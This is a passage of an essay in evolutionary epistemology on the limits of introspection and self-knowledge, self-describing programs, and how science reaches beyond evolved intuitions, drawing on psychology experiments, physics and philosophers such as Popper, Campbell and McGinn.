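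The two sides of the dilemma aren't equally bad, either. An argument that undermines itself, if its premises are sound, leaves people unable to go on believing what they believed before, while a circular argument merely adds nothing. Someone who has good reason to trust their eyes doesn't lose it by hearing a bad argument for trusting them. To get from circularity to suspending judgment, the sceptic also needs something like the principle Cohen discusses, that we can learn from a source only if we already know it is reliable. Alston, Sosa and other reliabilists reject this principle, and Machuca replies that they have no right to assume it is false. But he can't simply assume it is true, because he is drawing out the consequences of other people's principles.

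Machuca says that he reacts to the arguments by suspending judgment, perhaps because of his philosophical training or his evolutionary history. He does not claim that this is the correct response, or that he has shown that reason defeats itself. Someone who trusts science can take this as a warning against claiming to have proved that human faculties are reliable in general. A sceptic can hold Machuca's position without self-contradiction, provided they don't claim to know it is right.

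## What a mind can learn about its own workings

People who test their faculties one at a time can also test their ability to explain their own thoughts. Suppose a woman takes a jar of apricot jam from a shelf and says she chose it because she likes apricots. She seems to know this through introspection, just by attending to her own mind. A psychologist might discover that shoppers tend to take the jar on the right, which she could hardly notice from a single choice. A biologist might add that people like sweet food because sugar was a valuable source of energy for their ancestors. She could know any one of these explanations without knowing the other two.

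### Explaining a choice from the inside

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't tell what has influenced them. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers put off choosing until they have looked at everything, and so favour what they see last.

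They also described an experiment from 1931 in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they had tied a weight to a cord and swung it as a pendulum. Most said the idea had just come to them. One psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Even when Maier pressed them, fewer than a third mentioned his hint, and some of those may have been guessing. Maier knew that twirling a weight on a cord helped nobody, but everyone who saw him do this before the useful hint credited the twirling.

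These studies show that people can be wrong about what causes their choices and ideas, but they may still be right about what they were thinking. A woman who says that the right-hand stockings felt softer may be accurately reporting an impression that their position helped to produce. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. If so, the stocking study shows that people can't rely on introspection to learn why they have their impressions, but not that introspection is unreliable.

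Nisbett and Wilson had no special insight into these causes either. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, yet their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They weren't looking for an effect of position when they found it. They were trying, without success, to influence shoppers with smells, and noticed the effect when they counted how many people chose each pair. Someone who makes only one choice can't use this method. Nor does the count explain any single choice, because some people who took the right-hand pair would have chosen it in any position.

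### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch individuals in a mistake. They showed 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces to 120 people and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph that the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

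People explained these choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the choices they had really made. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, which can't have been their original reason. A few instead mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

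But people who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between the photographs in 30 pairs, and swapped the chosen picture in eight of them. People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers then revealed the trick and showed them a sheet of all 30 pairs, they correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people had never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and among the 35 people with usable measurements, pupils were wider on average after a swap than when people saw the picture they had chosen, even when they didn't mention the swap.

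Choice blindness seems more real for faces. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white portraits, people picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Neither experiment involved sleight of hand, and with eight swaps instead of three, people had more chances to become suspicious. Some may also have worked out afterwards which pairs had been swapped. The results therefore show that people's silence is poor evidence that they noticed nothing, though not that most people in the original study noticed the trick.

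Forgetting a choice is different from not knowing the reason for it. A man may know that he prefers a face for its smile and still fail to recognise the face ten seconds later. The made-up explanations are more worrying, because they show that people can give a fluent and sincere account of a decision they never made. If true and false explanations sound alike, we can't tell them apart, even when they are our own.

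### When people do know how they chose

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence in favour of introspection. In its main task, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then said how much weight they had given to each feature. Morris and colleagues worked out the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the stated ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a third study, about films, it was 0.57.

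The researchers tested whether people had achieved this by remembering their choices and working out what must have mattered. They showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for describing the weights accurately. The strangers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the people who made the choices knew something that their choices alone didn't reveal. They also did better than specialists expected. When the researchers described the task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

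People knew less about how they had combined the features. Some had weighed everything, while others had used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important feature. Between 35% and 47% of people correctly identified which of six methods they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The task also made introspection easier, because the researchers listed the features on the screen and told people in advance to pay attention to how they made their choices. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, although the average was still at least 0.75 without them.

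These results are compatible with the stocking study. A person choosing a home can ask herself whether a better kitchen is worth more traffic, and can remember doing so, but nobody asks herself whether she prefers things on the right. Introspection seems to work fairly well for considerations that people consciously weigh, and badly for influences that never occur to them.

### Instinct blindness

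Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, argue that most of what our minds do is hidden from us. We notice the few problems we find hard, such as long division, and overlook the many we solve without effort, such as recognising a friend's face. They call this instinct blindness. They think it has also misled psychologists, who study what seems difficult and don't think to look for the abilities that make everything else seem easy.

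Cosmides and Tooby illustrate this with a question that the neuroscientist David Marr asked about shop tills. Why do tills add prices rather than multiply them? Marr answered that addition matches our sense of how buying and selling should work. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing, the order in which the cashier scans the goods shouldn't affect the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr didn't go on to ask why people have this sense, but Cosmides and Tooby do. They think that human ancestors exchanged goods and favours for at least two million years, and that selection favoured those who were good at it.

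Selection could easily produce minds that don't know how they work. A monkey needs to know how far away a branch is, but it gains nothing from knowing how its brain compared the images from its two eyes. Keeping a record of the comparison would use energy and might delay the jump. So we should expect introspection to reveal the results of our mental processes more often than the steps, except where knowing the steps helps. For instance, a person who remembers the steps of a calculation can find a mistake in it or teach it to someone else.

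Cosmides and Tooby recommend starting with a problem that our ancestors had to solve, working out what any solution would require, and then testing whether people's minds meet those requirements. This can lead psychologists to abilities they would never have noticed by introspection. It can also mislead them, because a guess about ancestral life may be wrong and, as Cosmides and Tooby accept, many traits are side effects of selection for something else. Psychologists therefore still need experiments to test the ideas about the mind that they draw from evolutionary history.

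### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the American biologist Robert Trivers suggested that natural selection might favour people who don't know their own selfish motives. If animals gain by deceiving one another, he pointed out, selection will favour those that can spot deception. A liar who knows he is lying may then give himself away by looking nervous, but he won't if he believes his own story.

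Self-deception also has a disadvantage, since a man who convinces himself that he is a great fighter may start fights he will lose. Let *q* be the chance that others disbelieve a knowing liar, *r* the chance that they disbelieve someone who has deceived himself, *L* the loss from being disbelieved, and *c* the harm done by acting on the false belief. Self-deception then pays only if

(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *c*.

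The strongest evidence against Trivers is that people are bad at spotting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges recognised 47% of lies but also took 39% of true statements for lies. If a self-deceived person is exactly as believable as an honest one, *q* − *r* is only 0.08, so *L* would have to be more than 12.5 times *c*. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel replied in 2011 that such studies underestimate the danger to a liar, because the judges are usually strangers who can't ask questions and have little to lose, whereas our ancestors lived among people who knew them well.

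Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory more directly in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). After participants took a difficult test, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. This half then privately overestimated their results more than the rest did. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, and those whose confidence it raised were more persuasive. Trivers would predict both results, but people might have learned this overconfidence during their lives, and overrating a test result is very different from hiding from oneself a motive one would otherwise know about.

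Many failures of introspection don't need such an explanation, because nobody gains by concealing a preference for stockings on the right. It might better explain a denial found in experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, which showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Nisbett and Wilson report that participants always denied that the others had influenced them, perhaps because the truth was unflattering. But when Latané and Darley described the experiments to people who hadn't taken part and had no failure to excuse, they also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to themselves or anyone else. The participants may therefore not have known how much other people affected them.

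### Examining and redirecting one's own thinking

Even if selection left much of the mind hidden, people can reason about their own reasoning and redirect parts of it. The American philosopher John Pollock, in *Irrationality and cognition* (2008), calls people reflexive cognizers for this reason. He thinks this ability is what allows us to be irrational in our beliefs. If a creature can't correct a mistake in its thinking, there is little point in criticising it for not doing so.

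Pollock traces irrationality to built-in shortcuts that save time and are hard to override. He also thinks that many of the rules philosophers have proposed for rational thinking only describe what people do by default, and that it can be rational to break them. A wine buyer who learns about the position effect may still feel drawn to the last glass in the row. But she can correct for the effect, even if she can't feel it influencing her, by tasting the wines again in a different order or asking a colleague to rearrange them while she looks away.

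Pollock thinks philosophers have privileged access to certain aspects of rational thinking, and he treats their theories of rationality as scientific theories that explain what they find by introspection. The study of homes and films gives some support to privileged access, but most people in it could not say which method they had used. A philosopher who wants to know how people reason should therefore watch them reason as well as introspect.

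### An observer inside the system

Better experiments could reveal many of these hidden influences, but some limits on self-knowledge would apply to any observer, however it evolved. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that observers can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The proof applies to both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

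For example, a world might consist of three switches, each either off (0) or on (1). The first two switches make up the observer, and the third is everything else. The world has eight possible states, but the observer has only four, so it can keep only four different records.

| State of the observer | Possible states of the whole world |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 |
| 01 | 010 or 011 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 |
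| 11 | 110 or 111 |

If the observer is in state 00, the world may be in state 000 or 001. The observer is the same in both, so it can't tell which. In general, an observer with *m* switches in a world of *n* switches has 2*ᵐ* records for 2*ⁿ* states, so an average of 2*ⁿ*⁻*ᵐ* states share each record. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on counting. If two states of the world leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't distinguish them.

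The observer can still learn the state of the third switch by always setting its second switch to match it. But then it can't use the second switch to record anything else. Giving the observer a fourth switch won't remove the limit, because that switch is also part of the world. The observer would then have eight possible records for 16 states. Chris Fields, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin similarly prove in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) that a system can't represent itself completely by adding a part to monitor the rest.

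Someone else may be able to see what an observer can't see about itself. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* discusses a related limit, that observers can't establish whether their own observations are perfect. A second observer could check the first, but then a third would have to check the second. Similarly, psychologists can discover that shoppers prefer the right-hand stockings, but they may have the same preference when they go shopping.

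Breuer's theorem doesn't explain why the shoppers failed to notice their preference, though. It rules out a complete and exact account of the present moment, but the shoppers didn't need one to know why they chose a pair of stockings. They needed one small piece of information, and a human brain has plenty of room for that.

Some questions about oneself are impossible to answer for a different reason. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert studies devices that make inferences about a universe they belong to. Suppose someone asks such a device whether its next answer will be "no". "Yes" would be wrong because the answer wasn't "no", and "no" would be wrong because it was. More memory wouldn't help, and Wolpert's limits apply even to imaginary machines that can solve problems no computer could.

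### Programs that contain their own description

It may seem to follow that nothing can contain a complete description of itself. A description of a machine would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. But the American mathematician Stephen Kleene showed how to avoid this in 1938. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, puts Kleene's result informally as the claim that a program can have access to its own code. More exactly, let *T* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some input *w*. Then there is a program *R*, whose text we can write as ⟨*R*⟩, such that

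*R*(*w*) = *T*(⟨*R*⟩, *w*).

In other words, if a computer can do something with the text of a program, some program can do the same thing with its own text.

The trick is to use the same words twice, as an instruction and as something to copy. The following instruction does this in English:

Print the following words, then print them again in quotation marks: "Print the following words, then print them again in quotation marks:"

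Anyone who follows this instruction will print all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives a two-line computer program that works in the same way. Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* builds a machine from two parts, A and B. A prints a description of B. B reads that description, computes which machine would have printed it, and adds a description of that machine, which is A. Such a machine computes its own description instead of starting with it, as the University of South Carolina's *self reference* explains.

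Tarjan (2012) notes in *Recursion Theorem* that a machine that can describe itself can also reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann designed such a machine in the late 1940s. One part builds whatever the instructions on a tape describe, another copies the tape, and a third controls the other two. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine can build a second set, copy the tape and put the copy in the new machine. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the machine copies it. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

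None of this conflicts with Breuer's theorem, because a thing's design is different from its present state. In the world of three switches, suppose the third switch changes at every step and the others stay as they are. This rule is the same in all eight states, so an observer could record it without being able to tell those states apart. Likewise, a self-printing program may have only two lines, while the computer that runs it has billions of constantly changing switches. The program's text describes the program completely but does not describe most of those switches.

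Even a complete description of a design doesn't reveal everything the design will do. Keller uses Kleene's theorem to prove this. Suppose a program H could always tell whether any given program would answer "yes" to a given input. We could then write a program N that obtains its own text, runs H to predict its own answer, and gives the opposite answer. H would be wrong about N, so H can't exist.

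A self-description requires little self-knowledge. A program that prints its own text can't use that text to answer questions, and it has no knowledge of itself in any ordinary sense. People know many useful things about themselves but have no complete description of their own design. Even their DNA doesn't fully describe the finished brain. Its roughly three billion letters are far too few to list the brain's connections, which probably number more than 100 trillion and depend on growth and experience as well as on genes.

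### How minds learn their own history

A self-printing program contains a perfect copy of its own text but no record of who wrote it. Similarly, even with a complete description of the human brain, we would need to compare it with other evidence to work out which earlier brains it came from. We can also learn a lot about our history without such a description. Breuer's theorem doesn't prevent this, because evolutionary history doesn't depend on the exact present state of anything. People and chimpanzees have a common ancestor whether a particular switch or brain cell is on or off.

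In *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, Devereaux and Koppl (2024) argue that people inside a system that keeps producing new kinds of things can never know everything that is possible in it, and have to keep revising their theories. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to predict what evolution will produce next. But a biologist who can't predict how whales will evolve can still know that they descend from land animals.

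Colour vision shows how people can learn where part of their own cognitive structure came from. A person looking at grass can't tell from the experience that most mammals see fewer colours, or that her distant ancestors did. Biologists found this out by comparing species. Most mammals have two kinds of colour-sensitive cell, while humans, other apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia normally have three. In most monkeys of the Americas, the males have only two.

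Genes suggest how the difference arose. In 1986, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues reported that the human pigments most sensitive to red and green light are 96% identical, and that their genes lie next to each other on the X chromosome. The obvious explanation is that a copying error produced two copies of one gene, which then changed separately. Apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia share the extra gene, so their common ancestor probably had it. Fossils used to help date the branches of the family tree suggest that the error occurred between 25 and 45 million years ago.

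In 2009, Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and colleagues used a virus to add a human pigment gene to the eyes of adult male squirrel monkeys, which had been unable to tell red from green. After about five months, the monkeys could do so. The experiment removes an important doubt about the explanation by showing that an extra pigment can be useful to an animal whose brain developed without it, though it doesn't prove that our ancestors gained the same ability in the same way.

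Biologists can also watch evolution happen. Since 1988, Richard Lenski and colleagues have bred 12 populations of bacteria from the same ancestor and frozen samples every 500 generations, so that they can revive earlier generations and compare them with their descendants. After about 31,500 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When the researchers restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from later samples, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations. Such experiments test the general ideas biologists use to explain human evolution, though they can't reveal what happened to human ancestors.

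This evidence came from comparing animals, reading genes and digging up bones. Raimbault describes an "evolutive rationality" based on the idea of thinking that mirrors the processes that produced it, but none of this evidence required such mirroring. Introspection played hardly any part, although people had to report what they could see when researchers tested their colour vision.

The history of reasoning is much harder to recover than that of the eye. Fossil skulls show that the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and stone tools show some of what those ancestors could make, but neither shows how they thought. Cosmides and Tooby base their claim about exchange partly on archaeological evidence, partly on its presence in other primates and partly on the fact that all human cultures practise it, whereas a recent invention such as writing spread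 from a few places and never reached some societies. This is good evidence that exchange is old, but weaker evidence that selection produced a special ability for it, since people with good memories and similar needs might discover the advantages of exchange wherever they lived. Biologists could trace the extra pigment in our eyes to a duplicated gene, but an ability to judge a fair exchange may depend on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect on that ability and on many other traits.

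## How far science reaches beyond evolved ways of thinking

Biologists worked out how human colour vision arose by reading genes and dating fossils, which selection did not prepare anyone to do. Scientists often learn about things that their ancestors could neither perceive nor act on. If their methods can take them beyond inherited ways of thinking, some human knowledge may be objective in the strict sense, meaning that its truth doesn't depend on the knower's point of view or cognitive structure.

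### The mesocosm

Gerhard Vollmer uses the word mesocosm ("middle world") for the part of the world that human intuition is suited to. It runs roughly from millimetres to kilometres, from a fraction of a second to decades, and from standing still to the speed of a sprinter. It includes only modest complexity, since most people can follow one cause to its effect but go wrong when many causes affect one another. Gontier and Bradie's *Acquiring Knowledge on Species-Specific Biorealities* gives examples of things we can't observe unaided, such as the bacteria on our skin, the molecules in a table and the universe as a whole. If Lorenz was right that our basic categories are inherited working hypotheses, we should expect them to work well inside the mesocosm and perhaps to fail outside it.

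They do fail at high speeds. Suppose a passenger walks forwards at 2 metres per second through a train that is moving at 30. Everyone expects her to pass the platform at 32 metres per second, because speeds seem simply to add up. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) gives a slightly different answer. If people on the train measure a position *x′* and a time *t′*, people on the platform will measure

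*x* = *γ*(*x′* + *ut′*) and *t* = *γ*(*t′* + *ux′*/*c*²),

where *u* is the speed of the train, *c* is the speed of light (about 300 million metres per second) and *γ* is 1/√(1 − *u*²/*c*²). Physicists call this the Lorentz transformation. Common sense takes *γ* to be 1 and *t* to be the same as *t′*, so that time passes equally for everyone. A passenger who walks at speed *v* covers a distance *x′* = *vt′*. If we put this into both equations and divide *x* by *t*, then *γ* and *t′* cancel, and her speed past the platform is

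*w* = (*u* + *v*) / (1 + *uv*/*c*²).

On the train, simple addition is so nearly right that after she had walked for 80 years, the error would be about a twentieth of a millimetre. None of our ancestors could have gained anything by allowing for it. But if a spaceship travelling at 0.8*c* launches a probe forwards at 0.8*c*, simple addition gives 1.6*c*, while the formula gives 1.6*c*/1.64, or about 0.98*c*. If the ship shines a light forwards instead, *v* equals *c*, and so does *w*, however fast the ship is going.

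In 1964, Torsten Alväger and colleagues tested this at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. They used particles called pions, which were moving at more than 99.97% of the speed of light when they decayed and gave off gamma rays, a form of light. If speeds simply added, gamma rays sent forwards would travel at almost 2*c*. The measured speed was *c*, to within a few hundredths of a per cent.

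The formula also explains why the old intuition works so well on trains, where *uv*/*c*² is almost zero. Nagel described this kind of progress, in which a more detached view includes the earlier one and shows how far to trust it. Physicists who know the formula may still feel that the answer should be 1.6*c*. Papineau, in *The Evolution of Knowledge*, compares similar feelings about logic and probability to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which doesn't go away when you measure the lines. In his view, the quick process keeps running alongside the slower, better one, and people rely on the quick one when they have to act fast.

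### Instruments, mathematics and writing

An instrument turns something people can't perceive into something they can. Humans can't see ultraviolet light, as butterflies do, but they can look at a photograph taken with an ultraviolet camera. Since they see only the photograph, they need some idea of how the camera works to know what it shows. Donald Campbell discusses this problem in his last paper, published in *Evolution and Cognition* in 1997, the year after he died. An echo on a radar screen may come from an aeroplane or from a compact flock of birds. A more detailed echo makes an aeroplane more plausible, unless the radar itself could have produced the detail.

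Mathematics lets people find out what follows from an idea even if they can't picture it. Kober (2010), in *Über die Beziehung der begrifflichen Grundlagen der Quantentheorie und der Allgemeinen Relativitätstheorie*, a doctoral thesis in physics, says it still seems a miracle that physicists reached a part of reality that the human senses can't experience. He credits their interpretation of observations, abstract mathematics and analysis of concepts. It seems less miraculous if we look at the individual steps. The formula for adding speeds is strange, but its derivation is school algebra, and each line is easy to check. A mind suited to the mesocosm can therefore get far outside it by taking many steps it can manage.

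Papineau gives the everyday example of a cancer that affects 1% of people like you and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of those who don't have it. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that you have the cancer if you test positive. But we can work it out on paper by imagining 1,000 people like you. The test will be positive for the ten who have cancer and for 99 of the 990 who don't, so the chance is 10/109, or about 9%.

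Writing also makes up for bad memories. Papineau suggests that ancient astronomers began to keep accurate records because they saw that this would save them from false beliefs about the past. He adds that once someone invents a good method, such as long division, other people can learn to use it without understanding why it works. Reliable methods can therefore spread far beyond the few people who could have devised them, but many users wouldn't notice if a method stopped being suitable.

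### Popper's knowledge without a knowing subject

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that philosophers paid too much attention to what goes on in people's heads. In a 1967 lecture called "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", he distinguished physical things (World 1), mental states (World 2), and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments (World 3). A copy of *On the Origin of Species* belongs to World 1, a reader's belief in natural selection to World 2, and the theory itself to World 3. Popper held that objective knowledge consists of World 3 contents and doesn't depend on anyone believing it.

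Popper defended this with two thought experiments. In the first, a disaster destroys all our machines and everything we have learned, including how to use tools, but libraries and our ability to learn from them survive. Civilisation might then recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and he thought recovery would take thousands of years. He also imagined a computer that prints a book of logarithms nobody ever reads. He held that the book still contains knowledge, provided that someone could understand it.

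Popper argued that people can make discoveries about things they have invented. People may have invented the counting numbers, but they didn't decide which ones are prime. Many people guess that 91 is prime, but it is 7 × 13.

Popper uses "objective" in an unusual sense, for knowledge that exists independently of any one person's mind, such as a theory on paper. Such knowledge need not be certain or even true, so a library full of false theories would contain plenty of it. The truth of a written theory may also still depend on human cognitive structure. For example, a printed list of the colours of national flags will survive its author, but it describes the flags only as they look to people with eyes like ours. So Popper shows how knowledge can outlast the person who has it, but this doesn't show that it is objective in the strict sense.

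Writing mainly adds the chance to find mistakes. A person or an animal that acts on a false belief may die of it, but once someone writes the belief down, other people can criticize it without harming its author. Popper liked to say that we can let our theories die in our place, which resembles Campbell's idea that safer tests replace more dangerous ones.

### How scientific communities select beliefs

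Criticism doesn't necessarily lead to the truth, because it can also drive out true beliefs. Campbell had come to think that comparing the growth of science to biological evolution does nothing to justify scientific beliefs. He pointed out that variation, selection and inheritance describe equally well the Appalachian churches that some of his relatives attended. They also describe how Latin turned into several languages, but nobody thinks Portuguese is better suited to Portugal than Romanian would be.

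Campbell therefore proposed a stricter condition. A scientific belief is justified to the extent that the world has plausibly helped to select it from among its rivals. The world is never the only influence on what scientists believe, because a scientific community also has to recruit members, fund journals, reward loyalty and keep its leaders happy. Campbell compared such a community to a tribe, and conceded that scientists often don't follow the rules they preach. He still wanted them to preach the rules, because even partial obedience makes the facts more likely to influence their beliefs.

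Campbell compares experiments to a custom of caribou hunters, who roast an animal's shoulder blade and set off in the direction the cracks indicate. The ceremony keeps anyone's hunches from affecting the answer. In some ancient Egyptian temples, by contrast, priests used hidden tubes to make statues speak, so they could supply the answer themselves. Campbell thinks researchers are like the hunters, since they set up an experiment and hope for a certain result but can't control what they get. The comparison leaves out that a good experiment makes the result depend on the thing in question, while the cracks in the bone have nothing to do with where the caribou are.

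Scientists also check one another. Campbell estimates that a scientist depends on other people's observations for 99% of their beliefs, so those people's honesty matters a great deal. He doubts that experimental physicists are unusually honest by nature, but they know that others may repeat an important experiment and that repeated failures to get the same result would shame them. Campbell suggests asking researchers in any field, "If you are wrong about this, who will notice?" This is close to Lipton's test but applies to a community. Campbell thought social psychology did badly by this standard in his time, because journals rarely published replications and researchers gained little prestige from them.

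One of Campbell's examples is the British biologist A. D. Darbishire, who at the start of the twentieth century sided with his teacher against Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance. William Bateson, a leading supporter of the theory, questioned him closely about his data in private letters, and another biologist criticised his analysis in print. Darbishire then admitted publicly that he had been trying to refute Mendel no matter what, and changed sides. Campbell thinks both Darbishire's data and his surroundings explain the change, since others could cross-examine him and he could change his mind without losing his job. Clear evidence can even overcome political power, as when Chinese emperors of the seventeenth century replaced well-connected court astronomers with Italians who had no influence but could predict eclipses.

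Campbell acknowledges that none of this proves scientific beliefs are true. He assumes that science sometimes succeeds in describing the world and explains how a group of biased people could manage it. The explanation is useful even to people who already trust science, since it implies that they should trust some fields more than others.

### How people came to seek the truth

These methods work only if some people want to get things right. Papineau argues that two abilities that evolved for other reasons were enough for this, so humans did not need a new ability for discovering truth.

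The first is understanding other minds. Psychologists test it with a story in which Sally puts her sweets in a basket and leaves the room, and her mother moves them to a drawer. Children under about three say Sally will look in the drawer. Between three and four, they start to say she will look in the basket. A child who gives this answer understands that a belief can differ from the facts, and so has a working idea of truth and falsehood.

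The second ability is working out new ways to reach a goal by combining general facts. An animal may shake certain trees to get fruit, and throw things at bears to drive them away, without putting the two together. A human with nothing to throw can work out that shaking a tree would provide fruit to throw. Papineau thinks it is unclear whether other animals can reason like this. If our ancestors could do both, they could notice that Sally was wrong, want to avoid being wrong themselves, and look for ways to do so. The search for better methods would then be a by-product of these abilities, not something selected for its own sake.

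But having the idea of truth doesn't make anyone want it. Papineau suggests that selection may later have favoured a desire for truth in itself, as it favoured desires for food, warmth and sex. Animals that had to work out how eating affects their number of descendants before they ate would have starved. Similarly, early humans may not have realised that true beliefs help people get what they want, so those who wanted truth for its own sake would have done better. Culture could have helped, because once some people in a group began to value accuracy, selection would have favoured anyone who picked up the habit easily.

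Papineau's evidence is that people investigate the origin of the universe and other matters of no practical use, and that we ordinarily count something as knowledge however much effort it took and however little it matters. If a man spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden, we think he has wasted his time but agree that he knows how many there are. This evidence is suggestive but weak because, as Papineau admits, people may have learned from their culture to value useless knowledge. Some colleagues objected that selection should favour truth only when it is worth the effort. He replies that selection often produces imperfect designs, and that accurate information was so valuable to creatures who could plan that a general desire for it may have been good enough.

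The argument about by-products doesn't depend on this desire. It explains how people can correct their inherited ways of thinking without any ability outside nature, by using some inherited abilities to check others.

### Whether some truths are closed to human minds

The British philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are truths we will never reach by any such means. In 1989 he defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory that it cannot grasp through any of its ways of forming concepts. He pointed out that a monkey's mind may be open to things that are closed to a rat's, and that some things open to us are closed to the monkey, so it would be surprising if nothing were closed to us.

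McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He is confident that some natural property of the brain explains it. But he argues that through introspection we learn about our experiences and nothing about the brain, while through the senses we perceive the brain only as an object in space. He also argues that we form theoretical concepts by extending what we observe, as people arrived at molecules by imagining very small things. Extending what we see of a brain would only give us more objects in space, so we would never reach the concept we need.

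Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied in 2017 that McGinn uses "understand" in two senses. A person may fail to grasp a theory intuitively, so that it never seems to make sense, or may be unable to represent it at all. McGinn's arguments are mostly about the first kind of failure, but his conclusion requires the second. People can write down theories they can't grasp intuitively, work out the predictions and test them. The formula for adding speeds is a mild example, and quantum mechanics is a much stronger one.

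This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the limits of intuition are the limits of science, but it doesn't show that humans can represent every truth. McGinn could answer that physicists already had the concepts of speed and time when they corrected their beliefs about them, whereas nobody has the concept that would explain consciousness. But that answer depends on his claim that we form all theoretical concepts by extending what we observe, which the history of physics makes doubtful. For example, physicists describe quantum states with a mathematical function that doesn't resemble anything they have seen. The fact that nobody has solved the problem yet is also weak evidence for McGinn's view, since people failed for thousands of years before explaining heredity.

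McGinn agrees with his critics that truth doesn't depend on human cognitive structure. He doubts only that humans can always come to know it. A truth about the brain that we can't grasp would still be true, and a different kind of mind might know it.

### Alien science

In the 1980s, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that intelligent aliens might not have the same science as us, even though they live in the same universe, because science results from an interaction between the universe and those who study it. Aliens with different bodies, senses and needs might ask different questions, classify things differently and use a mathematics that has little to do with counting. For example, creatures that float in the atmosphere of a giant planet might know a great deal about currents and have no use for a theory of solid objects.

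Rescher is probably right that alien science could look very different, but different sciences don't have to contradict each other. A geological map and a road map of Wales have hardly a line in common, and both can be accurate. Aliens with no concept of a planet wouldn't believe that Jupiter is larger than Mars, but they wouldn't have shown that it's false either. Rescher's argument therefore suggests that the choice of questions and concepts depends on the knower, but not that the truth of the answers does.

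Gontier and Bradie make the bolder claim that each species on Earth helps to build its own "bioreality", that what counts as true for one may not count as true for another, and that there is no fixed truth to discover. Organisms certainly change the world, as cyanobacteria did when they produced most of the oxygen in the air. But Gontier and Bradie also write that physical and chemical laws limit every bioreality, and that the universe is about 13.7 billion years old. They don't seem to mean that these things are true only for humans. If they did, it would be hard to see how the laws could limit bacteria.

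### Objectivity as invariance

We can't compare our science with an alien one, but we can compare viewpoints that we know how to convert into each other. In his 2001 book *Invariances*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a fact is objective if it stays the same under the relevant changes of viewpoint. Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) sets this beside an earlier statement by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, that "objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms". (An automorphism is a way of rearranging or relabelling the parts of a structure that leaves all the relations between them as they were.)

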